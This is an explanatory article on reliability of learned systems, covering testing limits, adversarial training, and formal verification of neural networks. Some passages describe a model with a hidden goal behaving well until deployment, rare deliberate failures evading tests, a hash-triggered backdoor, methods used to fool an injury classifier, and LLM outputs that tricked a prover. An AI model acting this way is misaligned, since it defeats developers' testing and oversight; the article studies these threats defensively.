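# Formal verification, transparency and ensembling as routes to reliable machine learning systems

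## What reliability means for a learned system

A learned system, such as a spam filter, medical image reader or chatbot, is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Because there are no written rules to read, people can't use them to predict what the program will do on a new input. Instead, they usually test it on many examples and count the errors. Formal verification, transparency and ensembling aim to give stronger assurance than this count. Verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property, transparency means understanding how it produces its outputs, and ensembling means running several systems and relying on them only where they agree.

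### Networks, language models and distribution shift

Most learned systems today are neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU layer with weights W and constants b turns an input x into max(0, Wx + b).

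Suppose a single unit has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the ReLU passes the 1 on to the next layer. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, and the ReLU outputs 0. The ReLU lets a big enough network approximate very complicated functions, whereas any stack of layers without it would be equivalent to one weighted sum.

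A training program sets a network's weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, uses a formula called the loss to measure how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process directly optimizes only for good outputs on the training data.

A language model is a neural network that works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for a whole text:

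P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and a chatbot usually produces an answer by drawing from that distribution one token at a time. The same question can get a good answer a thousand times and a bad one the next. Failure on a given question is therefore often a matter of degree. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces some unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including some that the model almost always refuses.

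Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those used to train or test it. Suppose a developer trains and tests a network on handwritten digits from American schools. Many Europeans put a bar through their 7s and a long upstroke on their 1s. The network may read American digits almost perfectly but mistake a European 1 for a 7, and the developer could not detect this from the American test scores.

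### Average case and worst case

A system has high average-case reliability if a random input from D, the distribution of inputs it usually receives, has a low probability of leading to an unacceptable output. Worst-case reliability means that no input in a stated range leads to an unacceptable output, however unlikely that input is under D. The definition has to be slightly weaker for language models that draw their outputs at random, because they typically give every text some probability above zero. For them, the probability of an unacceptable output must stay below some tiny limit on every input in the range.

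A system with an error rate of one in ten thousand can still fail every time on one particular input, so the low error rate doesn't protect against an attacker who finds that input and sends it repeatedly. This matters little for a film recommender, but a great deal where one bad output can do irreversible damage. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe such settings using a measure of how well the system does its ordinary job and a notion of catastrophic failure that it must avoid in use. Without the measure of ordinary performance, the problem would be trivial, because a filter that blocks everything never lets anything dangerous through.

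In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets an input it cannot handle and performs badly. Its behaviour may be erratic, or may serve whoever chose the input. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Benign failures can still be disastrous in a high-stakes setting, but they do not push events in any consistent direction.

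Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to remove every benign failure in the worst case. Malign failures seemed to him less likely and perhaps avoidable. He also admitted that the line between the two can blur. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search all available plans for the one with the highest predicted approval. A small prediction error is benign by itself, but the search will tend to pick the plans whose approval is overestimated, and a powerful search then works against the person.

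### What testing can show

Random testing measures average-case reliability, but it is a poor way to measure small failure rates. If a system fails each independent test with unknown probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

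Three thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million such tests. A person may have to judge each output, and the developer has to start again after changing the weights.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a system that handles a billion queries a day would fail a thousand times daily. According to Jones and colleagues, deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands.

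Using information that a pass-or-fail result discards partly avoids this problem. Jones and colleagues estimated the elicitation probability p of each test query, even where the model had passed, and studied how the largest values grow with the number of queries n. Extreme value theory suggests that the score −log(−log p) of the riskiest query should rise roughly linearly with log n, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it. From 900 queries they forecast the highest p among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse (requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances) came within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a catastrophe, the fit depends on ten data points, and the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

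The 3/n bound needs that assumption too. Three million error-free tests on American handwriting are no evidence about barred sevens, or about adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen to make the system fail. The research organisation FAR.AI pointed out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that even AlphaZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level, is highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. FAR.AI worried that worst-case robustness would continue to lag behind average-case ability, contrary to the common hope that more capable systems would become robust without special effort.

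Malign failures could be even harder to catch, because the system itself would be exploiting the changes in inputs and the rarity of failures that already make testing difficult. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, described two possibilities. A system with a hidden goal might behave well until its inputs had changed so much that it was clearly in real use. Or it might fail at random, rarely enough to escape testing but often enough to fail eventually on the far larger number of inputs in deployment.

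### Searching for failures on purpose

The natural alternative to testing on random inputs is to search for failures deliberately. Adversarial training does this in a loop. An adversary, either a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the model fails. The developer adds those inputs to the training data with the right answers and retrains the model, and the adversary attacks the new version. If the adversary eventually finds no more failures, the developer hopes that none are left.

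Redwood Research tried this in 2022, in a project that Christiano had proposed. Ziegler and colleagues took a language model that continues fan fiction and tried to stop it from ever injuring a character. They used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because injuries are easy for people to recognise but hard to define in code. They trained a second model, a classifier, to estimate how likely a proposed sentence was to introduce an injury, and the system discarded every sentence that scored above a threshold.

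The researchers then attacked the classifier in three ways. First, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier scored as safe. Next, the researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to paraphrase such passages and kept the paraphrases that the classifier also scored as safe. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. These attacks produced about 19,000 new training examples.

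Adversarial training made failures harder to find. Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one, or 13 and 26 minutes with the tool. On ordinary text, however, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The test set contained 2,447 injurious passages among roughly 100,000, and every version of the classifier, including the one without adversarial training, missed two or three of them. The low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold of about 0.2%. At that setting the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, yet human raters found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. Because the classifiers differed by at most one miss, even 100,000 labelled passages were too few to rank them, which is a practical example of the problem behind the 3/n bound.

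Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool to build a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies on the spot. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier picking up signs of the attacks it had trained on. They also concluded that the task had made it too easy to fail by accident. In Christiano's terms, these were benign failures, from a small model that often could not follow the story, so the study is weak evidence about malign failures.

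Adversarial training remains in wide use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates it an effective way to make models resist misuse but finds that robustness problems persist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, still regularly misses them before deployment.

Christiano had given a reason to expect this. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th takes twelve days, the 25th a little over a year, and the 30th 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, and it will produce failures that the adversary never found.

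Some failures could evade a search over inputs almost completely. Filan quotes an example from the Redwood paper in which a model misbehaves whenever a cryptographic hash of its input (a string of bits computed from the input that is in effect unpredictable) begins with 80 zero bits. This trigger is probably too rare to matter, since only about one input in 10²⁴ would set it off. With 30 zero bits, about one input in a billion would, and a popular chatbot could receive such an input every day. An adversary who did not know about the trigger could do little better than guess, but someone who inspected the model's weights might notice it.

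### What the other routes ask people to trust

Verification would deal with the hash trigger by proof. A certificate covers every input in a stated range, so if the proof is correct, no trigger exists in that range, however rare. The person relying on the certificate has to trust that the specification describes the behaviour people care about and that the range includes the inputs the system will receive. It is unclear how anyone would write a specification for a requirement like "never cause harm".

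Researchers using transparency look for the mechanism behind a failure rather than the input that triggers it. They have to trust their interpretation of the system's internals, and that interpretation can be plausible but wrong. Christiano argued that malign behaviour in particular should leave traces during training, which would make the internals easier to interpret.

Ensembling requires neither a specification nor inspection of a model's internals. A second, separately trained model would be unlikely to share a trigger as arbitrary as a hash, so the two would disagree when the trigger appeared, and the system could decline to answer or pass the case to a person. This approach relies on the models failing on different inputs, but models with similar training often make the same mistakes.

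Current tools do not yet deliver all this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that interpretability and verification tools allow more confident assurances of safety, but that current methods depend on assumptions and are rarely competitive on performance.

The comparison goes back to two lists by Christiano. In February 2017 he named three approaches to reliability that might keep working as AI grew more powerful, without making it much less useful. They were adversarial training; ensembling and consensus; and "learning the right model", which means understanding a model's structure well enough to be confident that it will generalise correctly. His February 2018 revision kept adversarial training, dropped consensus, and added verification and transparency.

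He explained the removal only briefly. He wrote that the earlier lists had included implicit ensembles such as Bayesian neural networks, which represent many networks at once by keeping a range of plausible values for each weight. He still thought the area might contain useful techniques, but he had become too pessimistic to list it and did not say what had changed his mind. He still considered learning the right model unlikely to succeed.

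He offered hopes more than arguments for the additions. Developers could train a model to be easy to verify, and could choose a property that it satisfies by a wide margin. People who understood a model's internal reasoning could better predict when it would fail malignantly. He also expected the approaches to work together, for example with an adversary using interpretability tools to find failures.

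One objection to this research is that it may demand too much. Researchers could spend years looking for a way to know that a system is reliable in the worst case, when the systems people build would never have failed catastrophically anyway. Christiano replied that demanding standards help researchers stay honest with themselves, because they can easily decide in advance that things will probably be fine. He thought all the approaches on his 2018 list were very difficult, but he saw no convincing reason to rule any of them out. He came closest with verification, where complexity seemed to him a hard problem and specification seemed, at first sight, an impossible one.

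## How to specify what a model must never do

A proof about a model is only as useful as the specification it proves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, divide a specification into a precondition, which picks out the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which relates each of those inputs to an acceptable output. For a network f, this gives

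for every input x: if P(x), then f(x) satisfies Q(x, f(x))

where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A single x that satisfies P but not Q is enough to make the specification false. Some useful properties fit this form in one line. For others, nobody knows how to write Q at all.

### Properties that people can write down

Local robustness is among the easiest. Take one input x*, such as a photograph that the network labels correctly, and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x* if

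for every x: if ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(x*)

Here ‖x − x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single input number. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the specification covers every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel of x* by up to 0.1. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving such statements about ReLU networks. At one test point, the method found an input within a distance of 0.05 that the network labeled differently, and proved that none exists within 0.025.

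Local robustness is easy to specify because it doesn't require defining the right answer. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) points out that defining when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Local robustness instead compares the network's output on one input with its output on a nearby input. Some fairness properties also compare outputs, such as the requirement that two loan applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision.

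Designers of a control system often know what it should do in particular situations. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

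One of the ten properties in *Reluplex* deals with an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

- Precondition: the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on a nearly opposite heading. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.
- Postcondition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

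The method proved this for all 42 networks it was meant to cover. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the mistake was in the specification. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

Even a sensible property can fall far short of ensuring safety. In the head-on example, the aircraft approach each other at at least 1,940 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, even the strongest advisory, a turn of 3 degrees per second, would come too late to help.

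The ten properties also concern single decisions, while a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore tested a requirement closer to what people want, that aircraft starting more than 60,760 feet apart never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions and found flights on which the original networks failed even under these favourable assumptions.

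The most demanding specifications state the right output for every input. Bollig's example is a network that must output the larger of two numbers. A network with three ReLU units can do this exactly, because max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂. A second network in the notes has the same layout but different weights. It is close for some inputs, giving 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but it gives 10.853 for 10 and 0. A verifier checking for errors above 0.5 would have to account for that last input even if no one had tested it.

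Specifying what a model must never do is only possible where someone already has a complete rule, and then an ordinary program can usually replace the model. ACAS Xu was an exception because its rule took up too much memory.

### A true proof about a bad classifier

Local robustness requires only that a label stay the same, whether or not it is correct, so a skin-cancer classifier that labels every photograph harmless is locally robust at every x* and for every ε. A stricter measure, certified accuracy, counts only the test images that the network labels correctly and whose whole ε-neighbourhood the proof covers. This excludes the cancers that the classifier mislabels, but a certificate can still guarantee wrong answers.

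*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows how a specification can be wrong, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers tested a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. The specification assumes that a 3 is still a 3 after each pixel changes by up to 0.4, but changes of that size can be enough to redraw the digit. The researchers altered images within this limit, some with a program and some by hand, and asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with the people on 60% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

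The proof was correct. The classifier kept its original label, as the certificate said it would, while people now saw a different digit.

A smaller ε makes this less likely but also protects against fewer attacks, and the right ε varies from image to image. The ideal measure of distance would always put two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had one could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. The experiment used an unusually large ε, which networks for harder image tasks could not then handle, so it doesn't show that certificates usually mislead.

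### Is specification a deal-breaker?

The rule "never give catastrophic advice" is far harder to specify than any of these. The precondition is simple because it covers any message a user might send. But whether advice is catastrophic depends on chemistry, medicine, the user's situation and what the user does next. A list of forbidden words would block harmless answers and miss dangerous ones.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Christiano's 2018 list that the specification problem "seems like a deal-breaker" for verification unless other methods supplement it. Christiano had raised the same problem in the post itself. Their worry amounts to a short argument:

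1. A proof needs a formally stated property.
2. Nobody can formally state the properties that matter most.
3. Therefore, proof cannot establish the properties that matter most.

The conclusion follows from the premises, though it leaves room for useful proofs of narrower properties. Christiano offered three replies.

A neural network can serve as the specification Q, because it is a mathematical function and a formal property doesn't have to be short or handwritten. This makes it possible to specify properties such as "never gives catastrophic advice", which nobody can write as a formula by hand. Developers could train a model M to predict the verdicts of an overseer they trust, such as a panel of experts, and then prove that M accepts f(x) for every x. M can be much slower and more thorough than f because it isn't needed once f is in use.

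Christiano admitted that this moves the problem to M. For example, if M were Redwood's injury classifier, a story-writing model correctly proven never to exceed the classifier's threshold could still write the exploding-eyes passage that fooled the classifier.

**Building trust in steps.** In his next reply, Christiano tries to make M trustworthy through amplification. This is his proposal for building a capable overseer from weaker parts, for example by having many copies of a model work on pieces of a question. Developers would start with a weak model they trust. Many copies of it, working together, would form a slower but more capable overseer, which would be the specification for a new, faster model. Once the developers had proved that the new model met the specification, copies of it would form the next overseer, and so on.

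This resembles a proof by induction, so it works only if the starting model is trustworthy and a group of trustworthy parts is itself trustworthy. Christiano suggested making the base case easier by using weaker models, limiting them to a small range of questions, or replacing the human with a simple, explicit core of reasoning. He thought any of these might work but did not show that any of them does.

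**Doing without a specification.** The remaining reply is that a guarantee may not need a formally stated property. An adversary tries to find one input on which the model fails. Mathematicians call this problem and the paired problem of proving that no such input exists the primal and the dual. The most direct proof is to check every input, but this is infeasible even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, of them.

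Verifiers often get a much shorter proof by giving the adversary more freedom than a real attacker has. Suppose a network copies its input x, a number between 0 and 1, into two units a and b, and then outputs a − b. The output is always 0. If the adversary can choose a and b separately from 0 to 1, it can reach any output from −1 to 1 but not 2, which proves that no real input gives 2 either. The extra freedom can cause false alarms, because the adversary can also reach outputs that no real input gives, such as 0.7.

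Christiano proposed keeping this extra freedom and replacing the formula with an outside checker, such as the overseer. The checker would have to judge the adversary's impossible attacks as well as real ones. If a strong adversary still found nothing that the checker judged catastrophic, developers would have statistical evidence, rather than an ordinary certificate, that no real input leads to catastrophe. A person can judge an answer to a question, but it is unclear how they would judge a = 1 and b = 0, a state that no question can produce. Christiano did not explain how to build such a checker.

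He considered none of the three replies satisfactory on its own, but they left him optimistic that verification could be useful.

Shah also noted that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas an overseer's judgement takes time and effort. For a sense of scale, *Reluplex* needed about 1.5 million case splits to prove one property of 41 small ACAS Xu networks. If every split required one minute of human judgement, the proof would take almost three years of continuous work.

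Christiano replied that the specification would need only somewhat more computation than the model, so it should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. Shah accepted that he had probably been imagining a very fast model, but he still expected worst-case guarantees to need orders of magnitude more queries than training, especially in complex environments. Christiano wasn't sure this was true in general, because verification might not add much computation if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself uses nearly all of the model's capacity.

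Neither of them had measurements, and the answer probably depends on what the model is used for. Avoiding catastrophic advice may be easy for a model that can refuse any question, but is much less likely to be easy for one that must give useful medical advice.

### Specifications written by language models

Developers can also ask a language model to translate an English requirement into a formal specification. Researchers have mostly studied this for ordinary software, which is much easier to specify than catastrophic advice because the requirements are short and test cases often exist.

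Yang and colleagues asked six models to specify 164 small programming problems in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs. A specification passed if a language model could prove that it accepted all the correct input–output pairs and could not prove that it accepted any of ten incorrect ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1%. A successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one may result from either a bad specification or a weak prover, so these scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. Even on expert-written specifications, the best prover completed the proofs for correct pairs only 30% of the time.

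Results for other languages are also low and hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. Only one of four prompting strategies produced specifications that passed an automatic check of their behaviour, in 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%). The other three scored zero because of file conflicts and missing modules, so their results reveal little about whether the models understood the requirements.

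Passing a verifier can be misleading too. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on 630 C programs in *LiveFMBench*. Measured accuracy fell by about 20% when they excluded outputs that tricked the prover or ignored constraints in the code.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied what happens when the program is wrong. They had three models write specifications from an English requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 contained a mistake. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject these, but the researchers could classify each model's specifications as faithful for only about a quarter of them.

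Between 4% and 9% of the incorrect programs passed verification under a specification that was either weak or misled. A weak specification is too loose to exclude the mistake. A misled one describes what the faulty program does instead of what it should do, and was the more common kind for all three models. This is a particular concern for AI safety, because a language model that writes a specification while looking at another system's behaviour might just certify that behaviour. The study probably understates what the models can do, because the researchers turned off their reasoning modes and could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been right.

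A verifier can't catch such mistakes, because it receives the specification but not the English requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 faulty pairs of requirement and specification in the language Dafny, and the verifier accepts the code in every one.

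They built a tool to compare the specification with the requirement. One language model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that translation with the requirement. The tool's score was the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected, and it ranged from 88% to 93% across four formal languages. A single model that saw both the requirement and the specification scored 80% to 84%. A stronger model scored 91% to 95% when comparing them directly, and back-translation improved its score only a little. The results are encouraging, but the specifications were short and most of the faults came from simple edits, such as negating a statement.

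All these studies compare specifications with something people have already written down, such as a requirement or a set of tests. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Expert review can't fully replace the user's judgment. In one case, reviewers called a Dafny specification strong, but automated checks showed it was incomplete. The paper describes TiCoder, a tool that asks the user to approve or reject example tests and uses the answers to narrow down the candidates. People can judge a sorted list in seconds, but an expert may need days to judge whether a piece of medical or engineering advice could end in catastrophe, which brings back Shah's problem of expensive queries.

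## How a property of a neural network is proved

A verifier takes a network and a specification and searches for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the network violate the specification. The search may end with a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it, or with a proof that none exists. Often it ends with neither, because the verifier runs out of time or its method is too imprecise to decide.

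A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that declares every property true is complete. Proofs from an unsound verifier can't be relied on, so designers put soundness first, and many give up completeness for speed.

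### A network with two ReLUs

A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a developer wants to know whether y can exceed 1.5, 2.5 or 3.

Verifiers usually begin with an attack. The most common one, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input, moves in the direction that raises y fastest, and returns to the nearest allowed input whenever a step goes out of range. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, y is 1. Increasing x₁ from there increases y by twice as much, while a small change in x₂ has no effect, so the attack moves to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2. This disproves y ≤ 1.5. The attack never gets above 2, but that doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5.

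The simplest way to get a proof is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This method is sound and takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the upper bound on y is twice the true maximum. The units h₁ and h₂ can't both be 2 at once, because the first requires x₂ to be 1 and the second requires it to be −1. Interval bound propagation misses this because it bounds each unit separately, ignoring their shared dependence on x₂.

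Linear bounds keep track of it. A ReLU's graph has a bend at zero, so the verifier replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −2 and 2, the line through the two ends of the graph gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, which proves y ≤ 3. It doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5, because the line is too high in the middle. At z = 0, the ReLU gives 0 and the line gives 1.

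To do better, the verifier can split the problem by the sign of each ReLU's input. On either side of zero a ReLU is exactly a straight line, so no approximation remains:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum is 2. So linear bounds alone prove y ≤ 3, while y ≤ 2.5 needs splitting.

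### Bound propagation with splitting

CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, extends linear bounds to networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each unit with a straight-line bound in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses a line above the ReLU for each unit with a positive weight and a line below for each unit with a negative weight.

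For any α from 0 to 1, the line αz is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), and the choice of α affects how tight the bound on the output is. In the example, setting α to 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only that y ≥ −2, while setting it to 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes weights.

Splitting every ReLU quickly becomes impossible. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. Branch and bound therefore splits only where the current bounds are too weak. To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the example, it would go as follows:

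1. Without splitting, the bound is 3, which is too high, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.
2. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This case is finished, and the sign of x₁ − x₂ never comes up.
3. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and gets y = 2x₁ or y = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2.

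This takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, finishing a case early can remove an astronomical number of combinations.

A verifier can also split the range of an input, which works well when there are only a few inputs. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 and recomputing the lines for each piece gives upper bounds of about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4, which again proves y ≤ 2.5. But splitting the input range would never prove y ≤ 2, because however small the pieces are, the one containing x₁ = x₂ = 1 has a bound slightly above 2. Splitting on the signs of the ReLUs' inputs does finish, because a network has finitely many ReLUs.

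Each case covers only part of the input range, and a bound that ignores this can be too loose. β-CROWN accounts for the restriction by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound. In the case where x₁ + x₂ is positive, the verifier can add β(x₁ + x₂) to any upper bound on y, for any β ≥ 0. The bound stays valid because the added term is never negative inside the case. Outside it, the term is negative and lowers the bound at inputs the case excludes. The verifier then tunes β to make the bound as tight as possible.

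The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and uses a graphics processor to handle many cases at once. It won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between neural network verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The results show how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu instances that the best tools proved. α,β-CROWN proved all 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47 instances.

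### Solvers and reachable sets

*Reluplex* (2017) took a different approach, based on the general-purpose solvers that engineers use to check hardware and software. Such a solver takes the network's equations and the negation of the property, here y > 2.5, and looks for values that satisfy all of them at once. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It initially allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then fixes these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to keep fixing the same one.

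The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Better algorithms explain only part of this speedup, because hardware has also improved.

NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, combines bounds with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the solver records the reason and never makes that choice again. In the example, it would assume y > 2.5 and try setting h₁ to 0. The linear bound then gives y ≤ 2, a contradiction, so x₁ + x₂ must be positive. The same argument for h₂ shows that x₁ − x₂ must be positive. But then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, so no counterexample exists.

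Integer programming expresses the same choice as a number. For each ReLU with input z between −2 and 2, the verifier introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

These force h = z if a is 1 and h = 0 if a is 0. A solver that maximises y under these constraints gets exactly 2. If a could be any number between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints would give 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the same line as before, and the maximum would go back up to 3. This is why integer-programming solvers have to branch too. α,β-CROWN uses integer programming on some smaller networks.

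Set-based reachability instead tracks the whole set of possible inputs through the network. In the example, the first layer's sums turn the square of inputs into a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The ReLUs then map the diamond to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where h₁ + h₂ is at most 2. Interval bounds give 4 because they replace the diamond with the square around it, which includes the unreachable corner (2, 2).

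Exact reachability tools such as nnenum split the set in two wherever a ReLU's input can change sign, so the number of pieces can grow as fast as the number of cases in branch and bound. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, symmetric shapes that pass through a layer quickly but can't represent the bend in a ReLU exactly. One standard zonotope method bounds each ReLU between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, which puts y between −1 and 3. Sets are particularly useful for controllers, because the set of possible actions at one moment determines the set of possible situations at the next.

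### Training networks that are easier to verify

In the example, the bounds were loose because both ReLUs had inputs that could change sign. If the network added 2 to each of those inputs, they would never be negative, and linear bounds would give the exact maximum, 6, without any splitting. But the network would be easy to verify because its ReLUs would no longer have any effect, and it would compute a plain weighted sum, y = 2x₁ + 4.

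ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, instead makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that more of its ReLUs can change sign, without changing any output. Difficulty therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on what they are, so developers may be able to make verification easier by changing only the computation.

Adversarial training doesn't reliably use that room. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that it produces networks that resist attacks well but that verifiers can't certify in a reasonable time. The reason lies in what the training program minimises. For each training image,

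loss at the attack's input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

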